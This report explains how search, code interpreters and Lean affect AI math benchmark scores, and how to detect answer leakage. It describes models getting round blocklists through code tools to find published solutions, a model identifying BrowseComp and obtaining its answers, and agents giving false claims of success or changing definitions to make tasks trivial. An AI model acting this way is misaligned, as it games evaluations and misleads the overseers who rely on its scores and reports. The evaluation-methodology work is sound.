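Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. There were so few contaminated questions that each agent's accuracy on them has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5.5 points, so the 10-point difference is weak evidence by itself. The contaminated questions might also have been easier.

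Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which appears to mean percentage points. Rerunning the same questions gives better evidence than comparing contaminated questions with others, which can miss the effect. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions than on the others, yet blocking Hugging Face still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the contaminated ones.

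The effect on the total HLE score is

share of questions affected × change in accuracy on those questions

With 3.4% of the questions affected, a 15-point change on them adds 0.5 points to the total score, and a 20-point change adds 0.7. That is small compared with the whole benefit of search, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score. If the score rose from 7% to 21%, for example, the copies would account for 4 to 5% of the 14-point gain. Tool gaps on HLE in 2026 were typically 5 to 18 points, so an effect of the same size would make up 3% to 14% of them.

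Three further conditions help to show where the rest of the gain came from:

- With no search at all, the agents scored far lower on HLE. Blocking only Hugging Face cost them much less.
- With only Hugging Face available, they scored well below the level they reached with older pages from the whole web. Copies on that site therefore can't explain most of the gain.
- With pages limited to those published before the exam's release, they scored well above the no-search level but below the level with unrestricted search. The difference was particularly visible for Sonar Deep Research.

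The results with the date limit suggest that much of the gain came from material that predates the exam and so can't be a copy of it. Later pages also helped, but they include new research as well as copies and discussions of the exam. Perplexity's date filter is imperfect because it relies on publication data that some pages lack.

The researchers could have missed many leaks because their program checked only whether a web address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". It would miss a Hugging Face copy whose address used "humanitys-last-exam" instead of "hle", and any copy on another site. It could also wrongly flag a Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address, because that word contains "hle".

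Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that used those companies' own search tools almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because the tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3.4% rate may therefore be specific to Perplexity's search tool in mid-2025.

### A much larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI has published a rare pair of scores with and without access to Hugging Face. Its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model, released in November 2025, scored 44.9% on HLE with search, Python and web browsing. Moonshot blocked Hugging Face for that run. Without the block, the model scored 51.3%, according to a copy of the model card on FriendliAI, a model-hosting service.

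The difference is 6.4 points, or about 160 questions if Moonshot used the full exam. This is roughly ten times the effect calculated for Perplexity's agents, whose scores would have risen by only 3.4 points even if every contaminated question had gone from wrong to right. Unless something else changed between the runs, K2 Thinking must have found useful material on Hugging Face for a larger share of questions. More copies may have appeared by November, or K2 Thinking may have searched more persistently.

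The software company TrueFoundry puts K2 Thinking's score without tools at about 24%. Tools would then add about 21 points with Hugging Face blocked and 27 without the block, so access to that one website accounts for nearly a quarter of the larger gain. Some of the blocked pages may have been legitimate sources, but Moonshot gives data leakage as its reason for the block.

### Three levels of leakage

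The Scale AI study treated any retrieved copy as contamination, whether or not the agent saw the answer. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues separated three levels, each with its own detection method:

1. Benchmark metadata leakage means that search results point to the benchmark, for instance through its name or a question number. The researchers looked for known patterns in the web addresses.
2. Question-context leakage means that a page contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer. To detect this, they divided the length of the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question by the length of the question.
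3. Explicit answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and its answer. They had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer.

The answer detector was checked against human judgments on two medical tests. On one, it found 83.3% of the leaked answers, with no false alarms. On the other, humans agreed with 94.85% of the cases it flagged.

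The paper's main estimate is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. Its HLE test used 149 medical questions and no mathematics. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. On the 77 questions without metadata leakage, it scored 20.8%. The 4% is apparently the difference between 24.8% and 20.8%.

On the 72 questions with metadata leakage, the agent scored 29.2%, 8.4 points above its score on the other 77. This difference is weak evidence of inflation because its standard error is 7.1 points and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The researchers also tracked how the agent's chance of reaching the right answer changed during each search. On HLE, metadata leakage multiplied that chance by only 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.84. Explicit answer leakage multiplied it by 8.92, although this estimate is also very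 uncertain.

Search raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 37 out of 149. The detector found leaked answers to 3 of the questions, and the agent got all three right. If it would have missed all three without search, these leaks account for at most 3 of the 14 extra correct answers, or 2.0 of the 9.4 percentage points gained. The detector may have missed other leaked answers.

Leakage was far more common on older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer online for about a quarter of the questions. But frequent leakage doesn't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

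Leakage also depends on which sources the agent searches. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Similarly, restricting a model to reputable mathematical sources would not prevent leakage on a benchmark written from recent mathematics papers.

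### Blocklists

A blocklist stops the tools from returning certain sites or pages. In the April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the list it used for HLE, which has about 40 patterns and applies to both the search and page-retrieval tools. The harness converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes and blocks the page if the result contains any of the patterns. Some patterns cover entire sites, including Hugging Face and the homework sites Course Hero and Studocu, and others cover single pages, such as the *Nature* version of the HLE paper.

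The list blocks only pages that someone thought to include. Anthropic's September list for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 70 entries, including seven apparent mirrors of Hugging Face, several web archives, code-search sites and Google's translation service. None of these were on the April list, so Mythos Preview might have reached a blocked page through one of them. The September list no longer includes the HLE paper's preprint, though Anthropic may block that page in some other way.

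Google also used a blocklist when it tested Gemini with search and code on HLE. *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) lists "huggingface.com" as an example of a blocked site, but Hugging Face hosts its datasets at huggingface.co. This is probably a typo in the document, but if the blocklist used the same spelling and the harness looked for exact matches, Gemini could still have reached the datasets.

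A model can use a code interpreter to get around a search blocklist if the sandbox has internet access. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used command-line and Python tools to find published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and one case in which o3 did. Evaluators therefore have to apply the same restrictions to code as to search. Even without a search tool, a run with Python may include material from the web.

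A benchmark's publishers can restrict access to it or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers remove the benchmark from their training data. Neither measure controls what other people do with a copy, and Han and colleagues found copies of HLE with the canary string removed.

### Transcript review and re-grading

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 review every Mythos Preview transcript and flag answers that appeared to come from HLE-specific sources. This can catch a leaked page on a site that nobody had thought to block. But it could miss a page that contains the question but doesn't mention HLE, or a paper that answers it. Leaks may also be harder to spot in a transcript of up to 3 million tokens. If the reviewer saw only the condensed version of earlier text, the leaked page might have been missing.

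CAISI used a similar tool and had people validate every successful case it reported, but warned that the tool could have missed others. Anthropic re-graded confirmed cases as incorrect but did not report how many there were or who confirmed them. The effect of contamination on Mythos Preview's score is therefore unknown, even though Anthropic described its safeguards in more detail than most developers do.

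A model may also look for the answer key deliberately. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model identified BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and obtained its answers.

Marking a flagged answer wrong removes any credit for copying, but it can also remove credit the model would have earned without the leak. After updating its blocklist, Anthropic re-ran 11 BrowseComp problems on which Opus 4.6's answers had been flagged, and the model got 8 right again. Re-running therefore removed credit for 3 answers instead of all 11.

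Neither method affects answers that a model memorised in training. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on BrowseComp with no tools and no reasoning before the answer, and it scored 24.0%. Some responses still contained deduction, and 15.1% of the short responses were correct, so Anthropic treats 15.1% as the better upper limit on memorisation. If a model has memorised part of HLE, its no-tools score will be too high, and the measured gain from tools may be too small.

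### A procedure for checking a score

An evaluator first needs complete logs of the queries, the web addresses, the text of every page and the output of any code. A program can then search the page text for long passages from each question and flag any matches. Searching for the answer alone helps little in mathematics, because a number such as 12 appears on many pages. A person should then read the flagged pages and decide whether each was a legitimate source, using a rule written before the run.

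A random sample of the unflagged transcripts is also worth reading. If a reviewer reads 100 and finds no leaks, the true rate among unflagged questions could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a 2,500-question exam, that would be about 75 missed cases.

The evaluator then blocks the sources of the leaks, along with any known mirrors and archives, in both the search tool and the code interpreter. They should re-run every affected question, including those the model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on each question and the leaks made no difference. If the evaluator re-ran only the questions it got right, about 40% of the new answers would be wrong by chance, and the leaks would appear to have helped. Several attempts per question reduce the noise. The evaluator can also re-run some unaffected questions with the same blocklist to check whether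 the blocklist removes useful, legitimate pages.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,500 of 2,500 questions correctly with search and 1,250 without any tools. The logs contain leaks on 80 questions, of which the model got 60 right. With the leaked sources blocked, it gets an average of 45 of the 80 right over four attempts.

| Treatment of the 80 affected questions | Correct answers | Score with search | Tool gap (points) |
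|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original answers | 1,500 | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| Block the sources and re-run | 1,485 | 59.4% | 9.4 |
| Mark all 80 wrong | 1,440 | 57.6% | 7.6 |

The evaluator should report the original score, the re-run score, the number of affected questions, and the list of blocked sources. The re-run score is the better basis for the tool gap. The original score is still useful because the 0.6-point difference between the two shows how much the known leaks affected the score.

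## Separating the effect of code from the effect of search

Even after an evaluator has blocked leaked answers, a score labelled "with tools" usually combines the effects of code and search. To separate them, the evaluator has to run the model with neither tool, with each tool alone, and with both.

### The two-by-two design

In a two-by-two design, the evaluator switches each tool on and off independently and keeps everything else the same. The four scores are y00 with neither tool, y10 with code only, y01 with search only, and y11 with both. Code then has two effects, y10 − y00 when the model has no search and y11 − y01 when it does. The interaction is the difference between them:

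interaction = (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00)

Calculating the interaction from the two effects of search gives the same number. If the interaction is zero, the gain from using both tools is the sum of their separate gains. The interaction is negative when one tool can replace the other. For example, a model can either look up the number of trees with 20 vertices in the OEIS or calculate it, so the second tool adds nothing. The interaction is positive when a problem needs both tools, such as when a search finds a formula that only a program can evaluate.

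A published pair of scores gives only y11 − y00, the gain from adding both tools. If this gain is 10 points, code might provide all 10 and search none, either tool alone might provide all 10, or neither might help without the other. The published scores would be the same in all three cases, so someone deciding whether to pay for search could not tell which case applies.

### GPT-5 with each tool alone

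Schmitt and colleagues ran the four conditions with GPT-5 on IMProofBench's final-answer subquestions.

| GPT-5, IMProofBench subquestions | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| With web search | 60.3% | 50.4% |

Search raised the score by 8.4 points when GPT-5 had no code interpreter and by 0.1 when it had one. Code lowered the score by 1.6 points without search and by 9.9 with it. The interaction is −9.9 − (−1.6), or −8.3 points.

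With both tools, GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower than with neither. How this loss divides between the tools depends on which is added first. Adding search first raises the score by 8.4 points, and adding code then lowers it by 9.9. In the opposite order, code lowers the score by 1.6 points and search then raises it by 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives about +4.3 for search and −5.8 for code, though neither average was measured in an actual run.

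GPT-5 scored 54.5% in the benchmark's full agent, which adds a command line, SageMath and a submission tool. This is 2.6 points above its score without tools. A reader who saw only these two scores would miss the 60.3% and conclude that tools hardly help GPT-5 on this benchmark.

Even the code-only run may have included material from the web. In the full agent, Grok 4 used internet access to download textbooks and papers, and the Python tool in the code-only run may have had the same access.

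### How much could be noise

If the 129 subquestions were independent and GPT-5 answered each once, every score in the table would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, and the difference between two scores would have a standard error of 6.2 points. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error would be 8.8 points, slightly more than the size of the interaction. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −25 to +9.

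A paired analysis would probably give smaller standard errors. By Wang's rule of thumb, the 9.9-point loss from adding code to search would be 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the interaction about 1.3. The loss looks significant on that basis, but it is the largest of the four effects in the table, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

The benchmark's structure also adds noise, because the 129 subquestions belong to only 77 problems and the model answers all the parts of a problem in one conversation. A wrong idea about the main question can therefore make the model get every later subquestion wrong. If the parts of each problem always succeeded or failed together, the unpaired standard error of the interaction would be about 11 points.

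The scores can't be simple counts from one run over 129 equally weighted questions, because each question would be worth 0.8 points and two of the scores differ by only 0.1. The benchmark lets problem authors give some subquestions more weight, which would add noise. Averaging over several runs would reduce that noise.

Only the search-only score differs noticeably from the other three, which lie within 1.6 points of each other. The interaction would be zero if GPT-5 had scored 52.0% with search only, which differs from its actual score by about 11 subquestions. That difference is large for chance alone, but chance could still explain it. For scores near 50%, the unpaired standard error of an interaction is roughly 100/√n points, so an evaluator would need about 560 independent questions to distinguish −8.3 from zero.

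### Combined gaps for other models

For four other models, all from 2025, Schmitt and colleagues report only the full agent and the no-tools run.

| Model, IMProofBench subquestions | Without tools | Full agent | Tool gap (points) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43.1% | 57.5% | 14.4 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | 73.5% | 10.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 72.6% | 9.5 | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 54.5% | 2.6 | 5% |
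| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.4% | 39.5% | −0.9 | −2% |

Each gap has an unpaired standard error of about 6 points. Grok 4's gap is 2.3 standard errors from zero, GPT-5.2's is 1.8, and Gemini 3 Pro's is 1.6. Together, these gaps are decent evidence that the full set of tools helps some models, but weaker evidence that it helps some models more than others. Grok 4's gap is 11.8 points larger than GPT-5's, with a standard error of 8.7 points.

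These pairs can't show which tool helped. The search tools also differed, since GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 used their developers' own search, while the Gemini models used an outside service called Tavily. A poor search service could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing, although Gemini 3 Pro gained 9.5 points with presumably the same service.

The prompts also differed. Before each subquestion, the full agent's prompt includes congratulations for having "successfully completed the previous question", whether or not the answer was right. The no-tools prompt includes only thanks. The congratulations may make the full agent less likely to revise a wrong answer to the main question, which would make the tools look less useful than they are.

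### Did GPT-5 overuse code?

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 treats mathematical questions as programming tasks when it has a code interpreter, and that this distracts it from reasoning. They note that most of the models they tested did better with the tools, so the environment is probably not the problem.

Their hypothesis fits the 9.9-point loss better than it fits the other scores. If code distracts GPT-5 from reasoning, it should also do so without search, but the loss in that case was only 1.6 points. The full agent has even more ways to write programs, yet it scored 4.1 points higher than Python and search together. Both comparisons are noisy, so they weaken the hypothesis without refuting it.

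A variant of this explanation fits better. When GPT-5 has a code interpreter, it may start programming on questions where it would otherwise have searched for a theorem. This would explain why search helped only when there was no code interpreter. Counting searches in the logs could test this. If GPT-5 searched just as often with both tools as with search alone, the explanation would be wrong.

It is less likely that code used up the token budget, because the models almost always stayed well below their limits. Long printouts could still have made useful information in the context harder to find.

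Chance remains the simplest explanation, because one unusually good search-only run could produce this result. Repeating all four conditions several times would show whether search alone consistently scores this high on these questions. Until then, the 60.3% is a reason to test GPT-5 with search alone, but not a reliable estimate of what it would score.

### Numerical evidence in place of an argument

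A code interpreter can also change how a model argues, even when the final answer stays the same. In IMProofBench's published problem about counting stable graphs, GPT-5 used Python to calculate the first few values of N_g. It worked out from theory that the formula had to be a cubic whose lower coefficients depend on g mod 6, then fitted it to those values. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated N_2, N_3 and N_4 and claimed from these values that the formula was quadratic. Three values always fit some quadratic, so they were no evidence for this claim. The quadratic through 2, 9 and 21 gives 119 for N_8, but the correct value is 114.

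In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) use the term "tool-induced myopia" for a broader form of this failure, in which a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute. The model might enumerate cases when the problem requires a proof, or treat a successful test of many values as a general result. Calling Python for an exact calculation inside a complete derivation doesn't count as myopia.

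To find problems likely to prompt this behaviour, the researchers started with 3,472 competition problems, most of them from the olympiad collection Omni-Math. They kept the 1,679 for which GPT-5 judged that Python would be useful but not sufficient without further reasoning, and set aside 1,000 of these for evaluation. Only 13 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 passed this filter.

To check GPT-5's labels, two of the researchers labelled 40 random problems themselves. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had marked as useful but not sufficient, which would be 16 out of 21. So perhaps a quarter of the final set doesn't belong there, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

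Seven models then solved the evaluation problems with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 also judged solution quality by comparing a model's two solutions to the same problem for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. It compared only solutions with correct final answers.

| Model | Accuracy without → with code | Tool gap (points) | Judge preferred the solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
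| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | −1.3 | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 2.4 | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 19.3 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 4.4 | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 0.8 | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 0.3 | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 12.5 | 41.3% |

For five of the seven models, the judge preferred the solutions written without code. The exceptions were o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most. The paper's headline claim that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" is a relative difference. It comes from GPT-4.1 mini, whose solutions without code won 58.6% to 41.4%, a gap of 17.2 percentage points.

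Solutions written with code also did worse on the other measures, but these results are harder to trust. On average, solutions written without code omitted 46.2% of the steps in a reference solution, and those written with code omitted 48.8%. If the code interpreter let a model solve harder problems, its correct solutions would come from a harder set, which could explain a difference this small. A separate model that grades individual steps also gave lower marks to solutions written with code. But it rated GPT-4.1 mini far above GPT-5, so its grades seem unreliable for strong models.

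A typical example is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a few cases by hand and then wrote a program to test all the pairings up to some limit. The program found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The answer is correct, but the program can't rule out a solution beyond its limit.

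One inequality would have closed the gap. If the smallest number is n, no single product can exceed (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two must add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). Equality therefore requires n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. With that bound, the same program would complete a proof by testing six values of n.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions, ten per model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. They had selected the solutions most likely to show it, so the result confirms that the behaviour exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

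In another test, GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the model's ordinary solutions with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored without code. The changes in accuracy are within the noise, but one sentence in the prompt may have removed most of the small gain from code.

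GPT-5's final-answer accuracy on these competition problems rose by 4.4 points with code, and none of this evidence shows that code lowers it, which is what Schmitt and colleagues suspect. Tool-induced myopia would matter more for IMProofBench's main questions, where mathematicians grade the argument, but the two-by-two test covered only the subquestions.

### Unnecessary tool calls

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied models' related habit of calling tools for problems they can already solve. They ran 16 models with and without Python on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. They counted a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. On these problems, models made about 0.9 tool calls per question, and 14 of the 16 scored lower with Python than without. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.3% to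 95.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 98.0% to 86.5%.

The tool calls probably didn't cause all of the 4.3-point drop. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per simple question, so at most a tenth of its attempts involved Python. Accuracy in those attempts would have had to fall by about 43 points to account for the whole drop. A change in the prompt or the answer format is at least as plausible a cause, since it would affect every attempt.

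Sorting problems by the no-tools score also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its no-tools score on that problem will average 61% when the problem lands in the simple group and 31% when it lands in the hard group. A second run without tools would average 50% in both cases, so scores would fall on simple problems and rise on hard ones even though nothing had changed. GPT-5.2 solved nearly all of its simple problems on every attempt, so the distortion there is small, but it may account for some of the gains on hard problems.

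The training experiments are more informative about competition mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding only correct final answers, its tool calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. In a second version, each call reduced the reward by 0.05. The table compares the two versions, both tested with Python.

| Model and exam | Reward for correct answers only | Reward with a cost per call |
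|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 8.6 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7%, 4.1 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

The number of calls fell by about half or more, and no score changed by much more than one question out of 30. Most of the extra calls therefore seem to have wasted time without lowering scores much. If GPT-5 behaves similarly, frequent code use on IMProofBench would not by itself explain a 10-point loss.

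### When a tool checks the whole answer

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small checking program, verifies every logical step. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models can write Lean proofs of 341 results from advanced textbooks and papers. The model gets the exact formal statement of each result and often has to write definitions and prove intermediate results that Lean's library doesn't contain.

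Its tools include a scratchpad for running pieces of Lean code, the library search engine Loogle, and a build tool that compiles the complete submission and reports errors. Arnal and colleagues removed these tools one at a time and in combination on a fixed panel of 72 tasks. The model could still read and edit files in every condition.

| Tools removed | Tasks solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
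|---|---|---|
| None (three runs) | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| Scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| Library search | 35 | 44 |
| Build tool | 24 | 39 |
| Scratchpad and build tool | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Without the build tool, Gemini solved about 13 fewer tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 4 fewer. Removing either of the other tools alone made almost no difference. However, the scratchpad can also check Lean code, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it to recreate the missing build step on 26 of the 72 tasks. With both the build tool and the scratchpad removed, both models failed almost every task.

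The scratchpad and the build tool form another two-by-two design. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the build tool added about 4 tasks when the model also had the scratchpad and 41 when it didn't. The interaction is about −37 tasks, or −51 points. For Gemini, it is −22 tasks, or −30 points. Repeated runs with all the tools differed by at most two tasks, so these interactions are too large to be noise. An evaluator who removed only one tool at a time would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol hardly needs to run Lean.

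The small effect of library search has a similar explanation. Without Loogle, GPT-5.6 Sol read files about 55 times per task instead of 7, apparently to search the library directly. In a separate test on all 341 tasks, access to the textbook's own proof also made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with it and 200 without it. These models may already know textbook mathematics, so search could still matter more for obscure papers.

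Checking a proof in Lean gives a model much more information than a numerical check does. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a Python test of those 40 values would support the claim that it is always prime. The claim is false, because at n = 40 the expression equals 41². Lean would accept the claim only with a proof that covers every n, so every attempt to prove it would fail. Lean's error messages also show the model which step to repair.

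The build tool therefore runs nearly the same check as the grader, and a model can keep revising its proof until it passes. The difference is that a submission might compile after the model has changed a definition to make the task trivial, so the grader checks the proof against the original statement in a fresh workspace. Even so, 2,959 of the models' 2,969 final reports of success or failure matched the grader's verdict. The other ten were false claims of success.

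On IMProofBench, models seldom admit that they are stuck and often present a wrong proof with confidence. They can use Python to check that a formula agrees with the cases they have calculated, but this doesn't prove the formula. For some problems, though, a Python program can check the whole answer. A correct program that goes through every triple in Problem 15 of AIME 2025 establishes the count, because the problem has no other cases. The program for the six consecutive integers would do the same once the model had proved that n is at most 6.

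## Testing how the gap changes with the problem and the model

To learn what drives the tool gap, an evaluator has to vary the difficulty of the problem, the amount of computation in it, or the strength of the model while keeping the other two roughly the same. Researchers often claim that tools help most on hard problems, which can conflate these variables. Problem 15 of AIME 2025 is hard by hand, but a short program solves it. The OTIS triangle problem is also hard, yet leaves little for a program to do. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers is pure computation but not hard mathematics.

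### What a constant benefit looks like

If tools tripled the odds of a correct answer for every model on every benchmark, the difference in log-odds would always be 1.10, but the gap in points would vary widely.

| Score without tools | Score with tools | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 |
| 25% | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| 37% | 63.8% | 26.8 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
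| 75% | 90.0% | 15.0 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 |

If tools raise the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount, the gap in percentage points is largest when the scores with and without tools are equally far from 50%, one above and one below. The gap would therefore rise and then fall as a model is tested on harder benchmarks, or as better models are tested on the same benchmark. A rise and fall in points is evidence of a changing benefit only if the gap in log-odds changes too.

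On Humanity's Last Exam, tools multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.3 for o3, which scored 20% without them, by 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 40%, and by 1.4 for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57%. Because these multipliers differ, the shape of the percentage scale explains only part of the variation in the gap. Differences between the models and their tools could explain the rest.

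### Enlarging the same kinds of problem

A more direct test is to make problems harder on purpose. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates combinatorial problems from templates and uses a solver to find the correct answers. One template involves Golomb rulers, on which every pair of marks is a different distance apart. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 work, because the six distances are the numbers from 1 to 6. With ten marks, the shortest possible ruler has length 55, and ruling out length 54 takes a search that is impractical to write out. For each problem, the model has to give a valid construction or state correctly that none exists.

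The researchers ran twelve models on an easier set of 266 problems and a harder set of 329. They tested each model both without tools and with Python and general-purpose constraint solvers, for up to eight rounds of calls. The table shows seven of the models, with the gap in brackets.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Odds multiplied by (easier, harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% → 91.7% (4.1) | 66.9% → 80.9% (14.0) | 1.6, 2.1 |
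| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% → 87.2% (2.2) | 58.1% → 66.6% (8.5) | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% → 91.4% (7.2) | 51.7% → 72.9% (21.2) | 2.0, 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 90.2% (4.9) | 42.6% → 77.5% (34.9) | 1.6, 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% → 89.8% (14.6) | 18.5% → 70.5% (52.0) | 2.9, 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7% → 71.8% (−10.9) | 39.5% → 41.3% (1.8) | 0.5, 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% → 71.4% (2.2) | 39.5% → 36.5% (−3.0) | 1.1, 0.9 |

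For eleven of the twelve models, both the gap and the change in odds were larger on the harder set, so a constant benefit does not fit these results. But the harder problems are harder mainly because they require a larger search, so difficulty and computation rose together. The harder set also includes 14 more types of problem, and Pati and colleagues included a problem in it only if at least one frontier model had failed it. If they tested the models without tools when selecting problems, the selection itself would have widened the gap.

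The 28-point gain that the paper highlights on the harder set matches the average for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The average across all twelve models is about 20 points.

Sonnet 4.6's results show that the largest gains came from fixing invalid constructions. Without tools, it correctly judged whether a solution existed for 72% of the harder problems but scored only 18.5%, because most of its constructions broke a constraint. It would have scored 30.7% by answering "no solution" every time. A solver's constructions satisfy every constraint if the model has described the problem correctly. Sonnet also ran without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, so it had little opportunity to check its work in text. Its 52-point gap would probably have been smaller with that mode on.

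A model's score without tools is a poor guide to how much it gains from them. Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b all started at around 40% on the harder set, but their gaps were 34.9, 1.8 and −3.0 points, respectively. On the olympiad problems of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both started at about 45%, but o4-mini gained 19.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.3. Skill in text and skill with code are evidently separate enough that one score cannot measure both.

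The harness may also favour some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on the easier set is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model used all eight rounds without submitting, a strict parser graded its last message. This rule would most penalise models that work in many small steps. When Pati and colleagues replayed the logs with a limit of four rounds, scores fell by up to 37 points. The loss under a real four-round limit might be smaller, since a model that knew the limit could have planned for it.

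### Computation at a similar level of difficulty

Without code, GPT-5 solved 67.5% of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' problems, and GPT-5.5 solved a similar 66.9% of the harder MathConstraint set. Code raised these scores by 4.4 and 14.0 points, respectively. Python alone is not enough to solve most problems in the first set, whereas a solver can carry out most of the solution in the second. This suggests, though only tentatively because the models and harnesses differ, that computation rather than difficulty explains the larger gap.

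Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, asked whether code helps on problems that don't suit an algorithm. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to use Python. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 512 hardest Omni-MATH problems that a program could grade reliably, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The table compares the original Qwen3-8B, working only in text, with the trained model using Python. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

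| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH, 512 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 51.8% → 68.4% | 35.9% → 51.3% |
| 16 | 83.1% → 90.2% | 76.1% → 91.2% | 55.7% → 72.3% |
| 256 | 90.0% → 96.7% | 86.7% → 96.7% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

On a single attempt, code roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer on all three sets, although the starting scores ranged from 36% to 63%. These results fit a constant benefit well and show no sign that code helped more on the harder sets.

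Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (no computation can solve it) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). The trained model's lead was largest on problems rated 4 or higher, but it still led by about 9 points after 256 attempts on those rated 2.5 or lower. One published solution suggests how code can help with these low-rated problems. The task was to find the largest constant for which a certain pair of cubic equations always has a root of a given form. The model guessed √3 from a special case, used Python to compute the roots in several other cases, and found an algebraic argument for the bound.

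The 9 points measure the combined effect of Python and extra training, because only the model with Python had that training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version but left it out of this comparison. To justify this, they cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning raises a text model's score on one attempt without expanding the set of problems it can solve in many attempts. If that held here, training alone could not explain a lead after 256 attempts.

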